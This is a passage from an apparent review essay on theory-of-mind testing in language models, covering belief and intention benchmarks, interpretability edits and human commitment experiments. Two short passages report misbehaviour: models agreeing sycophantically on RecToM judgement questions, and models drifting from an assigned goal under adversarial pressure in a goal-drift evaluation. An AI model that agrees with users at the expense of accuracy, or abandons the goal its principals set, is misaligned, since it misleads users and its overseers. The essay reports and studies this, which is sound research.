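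The judgement questions are even harder to interpret. In RecToM, the models averaged about 35%, well below chance, because they nearly always said "yes". Li and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, a tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy. Their figures imply that a model could have scored nearly 70% by always saying "no", without reading the conversation.

In PersuasiveToM, by contrast, the question is about the strategy the persuader actually adopted, and the answer key marks all three strategies in the printed example as effective. A model that approves of every strategy would do well on PersuasiveToM and badly on RecToM, which could explain GPT-4o's scores of 98% and about 33%. Some of its approvals in RecToM may also have been reasonable, because a recommender can often choose between several good moves, such as asking another question about the seeker's taste or going straight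 to a suggestion.

### Do inferred states improve what a model does?

A tester can also supply the mental states and see whether they help the model interpret a conversation. When Chan and colleagues did this, all six of their models got better at naming negotiation strategies. Knowing the mental states can help because, for example, a camper who doesn't yet know what her neighbour wants has a reason to ask him. But the models were classifying utterances they could already see, so they weren't predicting what would come next. Chan and colleagues also didn't add incorrect beliefs and desires, which would have shown whether the content of the labels mattered.

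*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a test that is functional in Riemer and colleagues' sense. The model has to help a user whose request rests on a mistaken belief. In one of the 390 scenarios, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, an open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch. GPT-5 corrected the mistake and explained how to prepare the paste.

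Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of prompting. In the separate version, they asked the model for the user's beliefs, the user's background and a solution in three independent requests. In the guided version, the model had to first infer the beliefs and background, then use them in its solution. A language model graded the solutions against checklists, and its grades agreed closely with those of human experts.

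| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

These are average solution scores out of 100 over the four subject areas. Guidance raised scores in 22 of the 24 combinations of the six models and four subjects. GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26 when Ruan and colleagues told it to reason step by step without mentioning the user's state of mind, so the gain isn't just an effect of thinking for longer. Supplying the user's true beliefs or background generally helped, while supplying those of users from other scenarios lowered average scores, so the models were responding to the content of that information.

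Every user in BASIS is mistaken about something, so an instruction to work out what the user believes may prompt the model to look for an error, and supplying the belief shows it where to look. Adding users whose requests are sound would show whether the same instruction makes models correct people who were right. Even so, current models apparently don't make full use of inferences they can draw. The problem also occurs outside invented scenarios. In real coding sessions, Ruan and colleagues judged 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect, but AI agents noticed and adapted in only 19% of those cases.

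### Do better test scores go with better conversation?

If the tests measure something that models use, models with higher scores should also be better at tasks that depend on understanding a partner. Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか？* with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models took three tests of mental-state inference and played six dialogue games. In one game, two players with different lists of friends have to find the friend they share.

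Average performance in the games correlated at 0.85 with scores on FANToM, a test based on conversations. The correlation was 0.66 for ToMBench and 0.45 for Hi-ToM, both of which use stories. With only seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so only the FANToM result is significant. Iseno and colleagues suggest that improving mental-state inference in conversations may improve dialogue skill.

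Their more detailed results point to another explanation. Hi-ToM includes questions about where an object really is, which require no inference about anyone's mind. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.84 with performance in the games, compared with 0.80 for questions about what a character believes. The correlation was close to zero for questions about what a character believes about another's beliefs. A model that keeps track of facts well may do better at both the tests and the games, whether or not it uses what it infers about its partner.

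## Do the answers come from one model of how minds cause action?

A system could do well at both naming mental states and predicting from them without connecting the two. Gemini 3 Pro scored highly on both of DialToM's tasks, but the test scored them separately, so the results can't show whether the model used the same knowledge for both.

Suppose a machine has learned from novels that people who walk past a near café usually dislike it, and from travel advice that people who think a café is closed go to another one. If asked why a woman walked past the near café, it answers that she dislikes the coffee there. If told that she thinks the near café is closed, it predicts that she will go to the far one. Both answers are sensible, but they come from two unrelated associations, and neither leads the machine to infer that she might have walked past because she thought the café was closed. With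 other associations, it could contradict itself by explaining her walk with a belief that it would predict makes her enter the near café.

Psychologists who call mental-state inference a theory mean that a single set of principles both predicts and explains behaviour. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, derive three requirements from this:

- **Coherence:** the system combines beliefs, desires and the cost of acting in a systematic way to predict what someone will do.
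- **Abstractness:** it combines them in the same way whatever the subject matter, so that it treats a choice between films like a choice between fruits.
- **Consistency:** the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action.

A system can meet the last two without resembling a person. A machine that predicted that everyone would seek out what they dislike would be badly wrong about people, but it would be consistent if it also inferred that someone who chose an apple disliked apples.

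### Fruit and films

In the container task, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about the contents of each, and he likes at least one of the fruits. He will go to one container and take something from it. There are nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires, and Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict Jason's choice in all 243 resulting scenarios.

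The film task uses waiting in place of walking. Jason is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and since each lasts two hours, he can see only one. Each film is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. The table shows one item in both tasks.

| | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| What Jason likes | Apples but not oranges | Romance but not action |
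| What he believes | The box holds oranges and the basket apples | The first film is action and the later one romance |
| What is true | The reverse | The reverse |
| What will he do? | Walk to the basket | Wait for the later film |
| Given his beliefs and his choice, what does he like? | Apples but not oranges | Romance but not action |
| Given his likes and his choice, what does he believe? | The box holds only oranges, and there are apples in the basket | The first film is pure action, and the later one has some romance |

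A system that ignored Jason's beliefs would send him to the box, where the apples really are. Answering the backward questions requires the same reasoning. If Jason liked oranges, he would have taken one from the box beside him, so his walk to the basket shows that he doesn't.

In a 2025 draft, Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several sets of rules. The "human-like" rules use beliefs, desires and effort, and the others leave out at least one of these. The first three rows below give the draft's percentages, and the counts in the last two rows follow from them.

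| | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human-like rules | 87% | 60% |
| Agreement with rules that ignore beliefs | 66% | 49% |
| Agreement with always choosing the box or the first film | 74% | 45% |
| Jason should walk or wait, and GPT-4o says so | 34 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Jason should take the easy option, but GPT-4o makes him walk or wait | 29 of 207 | 97 of 207 |

In both tasks, GPT-4o agreed most with the human-like rules, which Muchovej and colleagues take as a sign of coherence. The 87% agreement for containers is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "box" would agree with these rules 85% of the time. Under the rules, Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he likes, which is true of 36 combinations.

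The counts are better evidence. GPT-4o chose the basket 63 times, including in 34 of the 36 combinations where the basket was the right answer. It could hardly have done this without taking into account both what Jason believed and what he liked.

They also allow another interpretation of the film task. GPT-4o recognised every case in which Jason should wait, and it disagreed with the rules only by making him wait unnecessarily. So it may have combined his beliefs and desires properly but given little weight to an 85-minute wait. Muchovej and colleagues also suspect that switching from effort to time lowered the agreement.

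The two tasks aren't quite equivalent either. Jason can take an apple from a box of mixed fruit and leave the oranges, but he can't watch only the romantic half of an action-romance. If he dislikes action, he could reasonably skip the mixed film and wait for a pure romance, but under the rules he goes to the first film. This could account for up to 18 of the 97 disagreements.

### The same answers in both tasks?

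Muchovej and colleagues tested abstractness by checking whether GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers to the matching questions about films. If GPT-4o applied the same abstract model to both, the correlations should be close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
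| His desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

They conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds, although its belief inferences come closest. But a person could use one model of how people choose and still give different answers in the two tasks, if she hates walking and doesn't mind waiting. She could also reasonably infer different desires. When Jason walks to the basket for apples, she concludes that he must dislike the oranges he thinks are beside him, but when he waits for a romance, she concludes much less, because he might like both genres and have time to spare.

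This can't be the whole explanation, since different assumptions about how much Jason minds waiting should affect inferences about beliefs too, and those matched fairly well. A fairer version of the film task would state how much he minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that, in the altered false-belief stories, spelling out the physical facts removed many errors, for instance by saying that people can see through the transparent bag. A model may therefore fail in a new setting because it misjudges the setting, even if it reasons about minds there as it does elsewhere.

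### Do GPT-4o's explanations fit its predictions?

A machine might have one model for fruit and another for films, each internally consistent. Muchovej and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

The stricter check used Bayes' rule to calculate, from GPT-4o's predictions, what it ought to infer from each action, then compared this with what it did infer. The correlations were around zero or below in the container task, and higher but still not close to 1 in the film task.

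This check relies on the doubtful assumption that the probability of GPT-4o writing a certain word measures its confidence in a hypothesis. Two of the nine possible beliefs explain why Jason walks to the basket when he likes only apples. If they were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives each a probability of one half. A respondent who named one of them with complete certainty would be giving a valid explanation, but her answer would correlate at only 0.66 with the Bayesian one. If Jason had opened the box instead, seven beliefs would explain his action, and the correlation would fall to 0.19. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, though this problem alone wouldn't make a correlation negative.

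The more generous check avoids it. Muchovej and colleagues took the states GPT-4o had inferred from an action, gave them back to it, and looked at whether it now predicted that action. The 2025 draft has the results:

| What GPT-4o had inferred | Containers | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 56% | 89% |

Each task had 18 questions about beliefs and desires together, nine about each action. Picking states at random would score 50%. When GPT-4o explained why Jason walked to the box or the basket, 10 of its 18 explanations led back to the action, barely above chance. In the film task, 16 of 18 did.

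Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences. That conclusion fits the joint questions about containers but is too strong for films. GPT-4o was more consistent in the task where its predictions were less human-like, which is a good reason to measure consistency and human-likeness separately.

The study has other limits. No people took the tests and the "human-like" answers come from rules, so nobody knows whether people would come close to perfect consistency. The only language model tested was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The tasks also have no variable for intention, because Jason goes straight from what he believes and likes to what he does, so a system could meet all three requirements without any notion of someone having already decided.

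### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of these studies with a newer model. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to perform similarly, because language models have trouble recovering causal structure from statistical patterns. Later results make that prediction doubtful.

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models released since May 2024 on a game that also involves containers. The model is one of several players who come and go while others move objects around. At the end of each turn, one player must name what is in a container and earns a point for their team if they are right. Before that, the model can do nothing or, for half a point, either tell someone the contents or ask someone about them.

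Suppose the model's teammate saw a ball go into a box and then left the room. Someone has since replaced the ball with a banana, and the teammate has to name what is in the box. The model should tell him. If he had stayed and seen the change, telling him would waste half a point. If an opponent is answering instead, the model should keep quiet or lie. To choose well, the model has to combine what the other player believes with whose side that player is on.

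When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent models did about as well as people at judging what other players knew and whether to help them. These models made more mistakes when they had to follow more changes in what someone knew or believed, but extra irrelevant events in the story did not consistently increase their mistakes. This suggests they were tracking the players' beliefs.

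One result counts against the answers coming from a single model of minds. Any player who was out of the room when the contents may have changed can't be sure of them. The newest models applied this rule to a teammate, but without written reasoning they failed to apply it to themselves and ask for information. The difference may be partly because the first case calls for telling and the second for asking. With written reasoning, several recent models reached human level in both.

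Better reasoning can also make a model's understanding of minds look more abstract than it is. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering coped better with reworded and altered stories. They think it more likely that these models find the right answer more reliably than that they reason about minds in a new way. Neither study compares a model's predictions with its own explanations, so GPT-5 and its successors could still be inconsistent in the way GPT-4o was with fruit.

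### Changing a belief inside the system

A more direct test is to find the part of a system that represents a belief, change it, and see whether the system's answer changes accordingly. If a machine predicts that Jason will walk to the basket because it represents him as believing the apples are there, then changing the represented belief to "the apples are in the box" should make it predict that he will walk to the box.

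*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes such a test. The researchers proposed steps a language model might use to answer questions about a character's beliefs. They then swapped parts of the model's internal activity between stories and counted how often its answer changed as those steps implied it would. Such changes are evidence that the model uses those steps.

Two studies suggest that systems differ in how much they rely on what they represent. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers trained networks on the behaviour of interacting agents and found that one agent's represented belief could be replaced at a time. They compared the new predictions with what Bayes' rule gives for the changed beliefs, and concluded that the network had learned a general relation between beliefs and behaviour instead of memorising cases. By contrast, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in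 Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that such changes had only weak effects in language models playing games. In a simple form of poker, for example, shifting a model's internal estimate towards the opponent holding a higher card affected its play, but less than it should have.

The poker result is about the model's own estimate of a hidden card, not a belief it attributes to its opponent. It still illustrates how a system can represent relevant information and make little use of it.

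### A network with separate places for belief and desire

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which anyone can make such changes, because it has a labelled place for each belief and desire. The paper cites Bratman's 1987 book and Rao and Georgeff for this structure. The network predicts where simulated pedestrians are going from their trajectories.

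The simulated town has 24 places, four for each of six purposes, such as eating, studying or exercising. Every walker has fixed preferences and a belief about which places are open. All of them are in fact open, so a false belief always consists in thinking that a place is closed. In the main version, walkers have either no false beliefs or between three and five. On each outing, the simulator picks a purpose according to the walker's preferences, then a place for it that she believes is open, and sends her there by a nearly shortest route. Doering and colleagues draw this as a causal graph:

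preferences → purpose → destination ← beliefs

destination → route

Preferences and beliefs affect the route only through the destination. The network runs this process backwards and then forwards:

1. It estimates the walker's preferences from ten of her past walks.
2. It estimates which places she thinks are closed by also looking at five recent walks. If she used to eat at a certain café and has stopped going, she may believe that it has shut.
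3. It predicts her destination from these two estimates and the part of the current walk it has seen.

The last step is the bottleneck because the part of the network that predicts the destination receives 24 numbers for preferences and 24 for beliefs, but not the earlier walks they were derived from. A researcher can therefore change one of these numbers and see what the network then predicts.

During training, the network received the correct preferences, beliefs and destinations for 2,040 walks by 15 walkers. At test time, it received only the walks. The table shows how often it identified the right destination out of 24. "New beliefs" means combinations of false beliefs that didn't occur in training.

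| Method | Half the walk | Whole walk | Half the walk, new beliefs | Whole walk, new beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network, current walk only | 28.0% | 44.4% | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Network, with past walks | 31.5% | 45.8% | 26.3% | 41.3% |
| The same, also trained on beliefs and desires | 31.5% | 47.9% | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| Network with the bottleneck | 36.3% | 55.6% | 34.4% | 51.9% |
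| Inverse planning | 34.8% | 93.1% | 34.0% | 94.4% |

Inverse planning has an advantage over the networks because its designers built in the assumption that walkers take nearly shortest routes. Among the networks, the one with the bottleneck did best. But in a separate series of five training runs, it was 20% accurate, compared with 25% for a network that had the same training on beliefs and desires but could use the past walks directly. This is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that the bottleneck doesn't reliably improve prediction. Doering and colleagues claim only that the bottleneck keeps accuracy competitive while giving researchers something to edit.

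### What happens when researchers edit the states

Doering and colleagues stopped each walk halfway and replaced the network's estimate of what the walker wanted. For example, if the estimate suggested she was going to a class, they could substitute preferences for places to eat. When the new preferences were entirely for one purpose, the probability of a destination serving that purpose rose by 34 percentage points on average. With more realistic mixed preferences, it rose by about 15 points.

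Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the walker's true destination as closed and the other places for the same purpose as open lowered the predicted probability of the true destination by 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones. When the results were averaged for each walker, only the drop for new walkers was clearly distinguishable from chance. Yet in the simulator a walker never sets out for a place she thinks is closed, so a network that had learned the causal graph should have reduced the probability to zero.

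They also put simulated walkers into the edited states and let them choose new destinations. The network's first choice matched the walker's in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the number of false beliefs. The walker's choice was among the network's top five in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. When false beliefs were few, marking the original destination as closed didn't lower its probability in this check.

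Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing desires made it much less accurate. Doering and colleagues explain that false beliefs are rare in this town, so they seldom alter a destination, and that the belief estimates are meant to allow editing. This reasonably explains the accuracy figures, but it also means that a network can ignore beliefs here and still do well, just as an observer can predict where someone will look for chocolate that hasn't moved without considering what that person believes.

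The belief estimates were also poor, so it made sense for the network to disregard them. The network correctly classified 76% of places as believed open or closed, but calling every place open would have been right 86% of the time. Its F1 score for places believed closed was 0.39 in the main test. Doering and colleagues compare this with a score of zero for calling every place open, but calling every place closed would have scored 0.24.

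They attribute the weakness mainly to the rarity of false beliefs, since F1 rose to 0.52 in a version with more of them. But in that version, calling everything closed would have scored 0.46, so the network's lead over that strategy shrank from 0.15 to 0.06. The additional false beliefs may have raised the score without making the network better at detecting them.

The bottleneck guarantees that edited beliefs and desires can affect the prediction, but not that the network gives them the right weight, because the network can also use the current walk to predict the destination. In this network, the inferred desires strongly influence the predicted action, while the inferred beliefs have very little effect.

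### A town where the theory is true by design

Doering and colleagues chose a simulator because real records of people's movements don't show what anyone believed or wanted. The simulator provides reliable labels for these states, but its walkers act on beliefs and desires only because it makes them. The network's designers built in this structure and supplied the correct labels during training, so the network didn't discover it. Those labels also resolve the identification problem, which would return with real pedestrians.

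Doering and colleagues acknowledge that if behaviour doesn't have a belief-desire-intention structure, the states the network is meant to infer are not well defined. A man who walks to the office out of habit on his day off may have no desire or decision for the network to infer, but it would still output preferences for him. Success in the simulated town therefore can't show that the framework describes people.

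For real data, they suggest using substitutes for the missing labels. The places someone often visits could stand for her desires, although she may visit the dentist often without wanting to be there. To study beliefs, researchers could check whether she changes her route only after a public announcement that a service has closed. This test is promising because the date of the announcement is known independently of her behaviour.

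Unlike AutoToM, the network has an explicit variable for intention. Doering and colleagues say that an intention is a committed plan, but that in this setting the plan reduces to the walker's destination. She picks one place per walk, and her beliefs stay fixed until she arrives, so she never has a reason to reconsider. The network could predict every destination correctly without representing what would make her turn back.

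## What would show that a machine can infer a commitment?

The pedestrians in Doering and colleagues' simulated town never have a reason to turn back, and the same is true of much everyday behaviour. If a woman prefers the far café and has also decided to go there, a machine can answer any question about her decision by reporting her preference, so a tester can't tell which of the two it has inferred. The tester needs cases in which someone's decision and her strongest desire would lead to different actions, just as the false-belief task needs a belief that differs from the facts.

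### Meaning to hit a can and wanting the prize

Psychologists met this problem when they tested children. Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998), in *Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism*, objected that earlier experiments had asked children whether they "meant to" produce a result that they also wanted, so a child could answer correctly by thinking only about what she wanted. But intentions and desires have different conditions of success. A gift of carrots will satisfy someone's desire for carrots, but it won't fulfil her intention to grow carrots, because she has to get them by growing them.

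Phillips and colleagues therefore built a shooting game in which the child wanted one thing and aimed at another. Six coloured cans stood on a wall, and some had sweets or raisins inside. The child chose a colour, the experimenter put a card of that colour in front of her as a reminder, and the child fired an electronic water pistol. The experimenter secretly controlled which can fell. The child then opened it and was asked, "Which colour did you mean to shoot?" Each child had four trials of each kind listed in the table. The table gives the average number of correct answers for 23 children of each age. Guessing would score 2.

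| What happened | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen can fell and held a prize | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| The chosen can fell and was empty | 2.83 | 3.74 |
| Another can fell and held a prize | 3.35 | 3.78 |
| Another can fell and was empty | 3.43 | 3.96 |

Four-year-olds did worst when they hit the can they had chosen and found it empty. They tended to say that they had meant to hit the other colour, although the reminder card was in front of them. A child who confused what she meant to do with what she wanted would make this mistake. But Phillips and colleagues suggest that some children may have named the other can in the hope of being allowed to open it. Confusion with desire also doesn't explain the four-year-olds' mistakes when the wrong can fell, since the prize made no reliable difference there.

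Of the 17 four-year-olds who passed two standard false-belief tasks, 14 failed the intention test. This suggests children come to understand intention later than false belief, but it is unclear from the paper what a child had to do to pass overall. Proft, Schuenemann and Rakoczy (2019) describe a similar contrast in the wider literature, where nine-month-olds distinguish deliberate acts from accidents but children under five fail verbal tests of how intentions differ from desires.

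A tester could easily turn the shooting game into a story for a language model, but the model would only have to repeat the colour the child chose. The game also involves very little commitment, because the shot is over in a moment and nothing happens between choosing a can and firing that could change the child's mind.

### Two equally good restaurants

Researchers can observe commitment only in an action that takes long enough for something to go wrong. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had people steer a figure across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible, with a bonus for efficiency. The instructions didn't mention intention or commitment. For comparison, the researchers ran a program on the same maps. At each step, it favoured the move with the highest expected reward, with some random error. It had the equivalent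 of beliefs and desires, but no decision that lasted from one step to the next.

The first experiment tested whether people keep a goal after a disturbance has made it worse. The 50 participants knew that a random drift would sometimes push the figure into a neighbouring square. On the last trial, the researchers planned the drift. As soon as a participant stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the figure moved the opposite way, which left the chosen restaurant about two steps further away than the other one. Even so, 35 participants (70%) went to the restaurant they had first chosen. The program never did so in its 50 runs.

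In the second experiment, barriers created crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other could still lead to either. On the maps Cheng and colleagues analysed, the two paths were equally good for anyone who only wanted to arrive quickly, and the program favoured neither. People took the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time when they reached the crossroads after four steps, and 80% of the time when they reached it after six.

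An online repeat with new participants found a smaller preference, 64% after four steps. When the crossroads came at the start, the preference reversed, and people took the path with one destination 34% of the time, as if to keep their options open until they had made up their minds. In a control version, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths led to both of them. The two preferences disappeared, so the shape of the barriers can't explain the result.

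The third experiment tested whether people settle on a later goal before they have reached the first. Twenty participants moved a figure to collect dots, with two on the screen at a time. When the figure reached one dot, the other stayed in place and a new one appeared. If the old and new dots were equally far away, people chose the old one more often, while the program chose each equally often. People also set off sooner for the old dot (after 353 milliseconds, compared with 405 for a new one).

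This commitment was weak, and people usually gave it up when keeping it took several extra steps. When the old dot was five steps further away than the new one, they went to the old dot on 17% of trials, compared with 4% for the new dot when it was the further one by the same distance.

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. When the old and new dots were equally far away, the six-year-olds chose the old dot 58% of the time, close to the adults' 60%. The five-year-olds chose it 42% of the time, which suggests a preference for the new dot, although the 95% interval reaches 50%. The difference between the age groups is clear. Children who were better at keeping a cue in mind during a separate attention task chose old dots more often (a correlation of 0.40, or 0.32 after controlling for age). Zhai and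 colleagues infer that commitment depends on being able to direct attention in advance.

These experiments show when people commit themselves. They don't show when a child, or a machine, can recognise that somebody else has done so.

### Effort, habit and stable rewards

The program in these experiments is a weak comparison because it has no penalty for switching restaurants. If its designers had added a penalty equal to three steps, it too would usually have gone back to its original choice after the planned drift. The first experiment therefore can't distinguish a commitment from a switching penalty.

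The crossroads are harder to explain this way, because taking the open path doesn't force anyone to switch. Cheng and colleagues consider whether people chose the path with one destination to save mental effort, since they would no longer have to keep comparing two. But they point out that working out which path is which also takes effort, and that people preferred the open path when the crossroads came first. They still expect mental effort to be part of the full explanation.

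Bratman would agree, because one of his reasons for thinking that people need intentions is that intentions save deliberation. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, likewise argue that persistence, often dismissed as a bias, saves mental effort, shields a goal from interference and keeps people motivated when rewards are distant. Evidence that people recalculate at every step whether switching is worth the effort would count against Bratman, because they would not have settled on a goal.

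People may also persist because they don't notice the better option. In a doctoral thesis, Holton (2024) proposes that commitment works through attention, which favours completing the chosen goal at the expense of better alternatives. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain were less committed to their goals, and did better than others in settings where people tend to persist too long. If attention to a goal keeps someone from noticing the alternatives, an observer could explain her persistence by the beliefs she lacks, without mentioning a decision.

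The table lists comparisons that could separate these explanations from commitment.

| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result if the explanation is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of making a new plan | Draw the shortest route to each restaurant on the screen | People stop persisting |
| Habit or momentum | Have the computer steer some people's first steps for them | They persist as much as people who chose the route |
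| Not noticing the alternative | Have people confirm which restaurant is now closer before they move | People stop persisting |
| Stable rewards | Have some people fix a day for an unpleasant task and leave others free | Fixing a day makes no difference |

Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz that already provides some evidence on the first comparison. Chu and Schulz showed children aged four to six and adults cartoons of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one, and had them choose one. Both groups tended to stick with their choice after it became the harder of the two, although switching would have taken almost no planning.

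The last comparison comes from a dispute about whether long projects need intentions. On one view, someone spends half a day assembling a cupboard because carrying on seems best at each moment. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference abstract, tests this view against a burdensome task that must be finished before Friday but can be put off on each day from Monday to Thursday. Putting it off always avoids the burden for now, yet people can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it.

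The abstract rejects three possible replies on behalf of the reward-based view. The first is that doing the task early shows it wasn't really costly, the second is that the person responds to the growing risk of missing the deadline, and the third is that she has rehearsed the whole sequence in her mind. The first is weak because it would fit any behaviour. The second is more plausible, and the comparison in the table would test it, since the risk is the same whether or not people fix a day.

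An older experiment by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter, which Cheng and colleagues also describe, comes close to this comparison. People listed projects for the Christmas holidays, and those told to plan in more detail completed more of them. But planning may also have helped them remember the projects or see how to do them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the decision.

People also persist more when they play alongside someone else. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the planned drift. Of the people who played alone, 56% kept to the restaurant that was now further away. This rose to 88% when they played alongside a program they took for another person, and to 92% alongside a real person. The other player didn't affect anyone's score, so a model with a fixed penalty for switching doesn't predict the increase.

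Good manners might predict it, though. Players tended to avoid the restaurant the other player was heading for, and someone who has left a restaurant to a stranger has a reason not to turn back towards it. But manners of this kind can't explain why people also persisted more when the other person just sat in the room reading a book. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment has social roots because it makes people easier to predict.

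### From persisting to recognising persistence

With one change, the restaurant game would make a good test for machines. The tester would show the machine a walk up to the moment after the push and ask where the figure will go next. An observer that considers only beliefs and desires should choose the restaurant that is now closer. One that has inferred a commitment should give the original restaurant a substantial probability. It shouldn't be certain, because only 56% to 70% of people playing alone went back to their original restaurant.

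Correct answers to this one question wouldn't be enough. A machine could get them right by assuming that people keep going wherever they first headed, without any idea of a decision. The tester should therefore include walks in which the push is much larger or the chosen restaurant has closed. Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies differ in what would make an agent give up.

Instead of human players, a program could produce the walks. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, wrote one for the restaurant game. It works as follows:

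1. The program starts by moving in whatever way best serves both goals on average.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate which goal an imagined onlooker would infer from its moves so far.
3. Once one goal is sufficiently more probable than the other, it picks a goal at random according to those probabilities.
4. From then on, it ignores the reward for the other goal and favours positions that make its choice obvious to the onlooker.

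After a push that left the two restaurants equally far away, this program returned to its original choice 90% of the time. A version without steps 2 to 4 did so 55% of the time, which is about chance. The full program also preferred paths with one destination, as people do, though the researchers had tuned two of its settings to match people's choices at the crossroads. The program records whether it has committed itself and to what, so a tester could tell a committed figure from an uncommitted one even if both stood in the same square with the same rewards ahead of them.

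### What current tests ask machines

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to require a machine to predict whether another agent will keep to a decision once a better option turns up. Several come close. For example, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) applies language models to goal recognition, the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve. A machine that recognises an agent's goal would still have to work out what would make the agent abandon it.

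*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a numerical measure of intention for agents that pursue rewards. By this measure, an agent is committed to a goal if its score for that goal stays high from some point on, and falls substantially only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it. This definition fits the single-minded robot that delivers its parcel after the recipient has cancelled. But an agent that follows a stable reward would also keep a high score as long as no better option appeared, so the measure needs to be tested with the same disturbances as the restaurant game.

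Other researchers study whether language models stick to their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which of six potions to learn to brew. People gradually explored the recipes, whereas most models either kept repeating one that worked or did surprisingly badly. An unchanging reward would explain why a model brews the same potion a hundred times just as well as persistence would.

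An evaluation of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), gave models one goal, such as making a profit from shares, and later a competing one, such as reducing the emissions of the companies they invested in. At the end, the researchers asked the models to state their goal. The models reported a changed goal more often when the researchers had also put them under adversarial pressure than after a simple switch. After a simple switch, the models that had drifted almost always described a mixture of the two goals. Neither study tests whether a model can tell how firmly someone else holds a goal.

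Questions about side effects are more common. Many are based on a 2003 experiment by Joshua Knobe about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring how it will affect the environment. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates the experiment for AI agents that simulate human participants, reports that 82% of people in the original judged that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally when the programme harmed it, but only 23% judged that he had helped it intentionally when the programme helped.

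*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that three families of language models showed little of this difference after their initial training. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its use, increased the difference in all three, so the models came to resemble people more closely. But people's answers change with the moral quality of the side effect, while the chairman's plan is the same whether the side effect is good or bad. Like Bratman's runner, who wears down his sneakers intentionally without intending to, the chairman shows that asking what someone did intentionally is different from asking what he had settled on.

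Scenarios that contrast means with side effects are closer to the case of the two bombers. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), people judged a harm to be more intended when it was a means to the agent's end than when it was a side effect. Whether the harm was avoidable affected their judgements even more. The judgements of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 correlated positively with people's, but the two models agreed with each other less about intention (a correlation of 0.30) than about whether the act was permissible (0.63). Both models are now about three years old.

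*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a definition of intention that a tester could use to write an answer key for such scenarios. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Staying at base would suit Strategic Bomber just as well if the munitions plant were certain to blow up anyway, so he intends to destroy the plant. A guarantee that the children would die if he stayed at base wouldn't make staying any better for him, so he doesn't intend their deaths.

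This clearly separates aims from side effects, but it depends only on what the agent believes and how good each result would be for the agent. A machine could therefore answer every such question correctly from beliefs and desires alone.

### An illustrative set of questions

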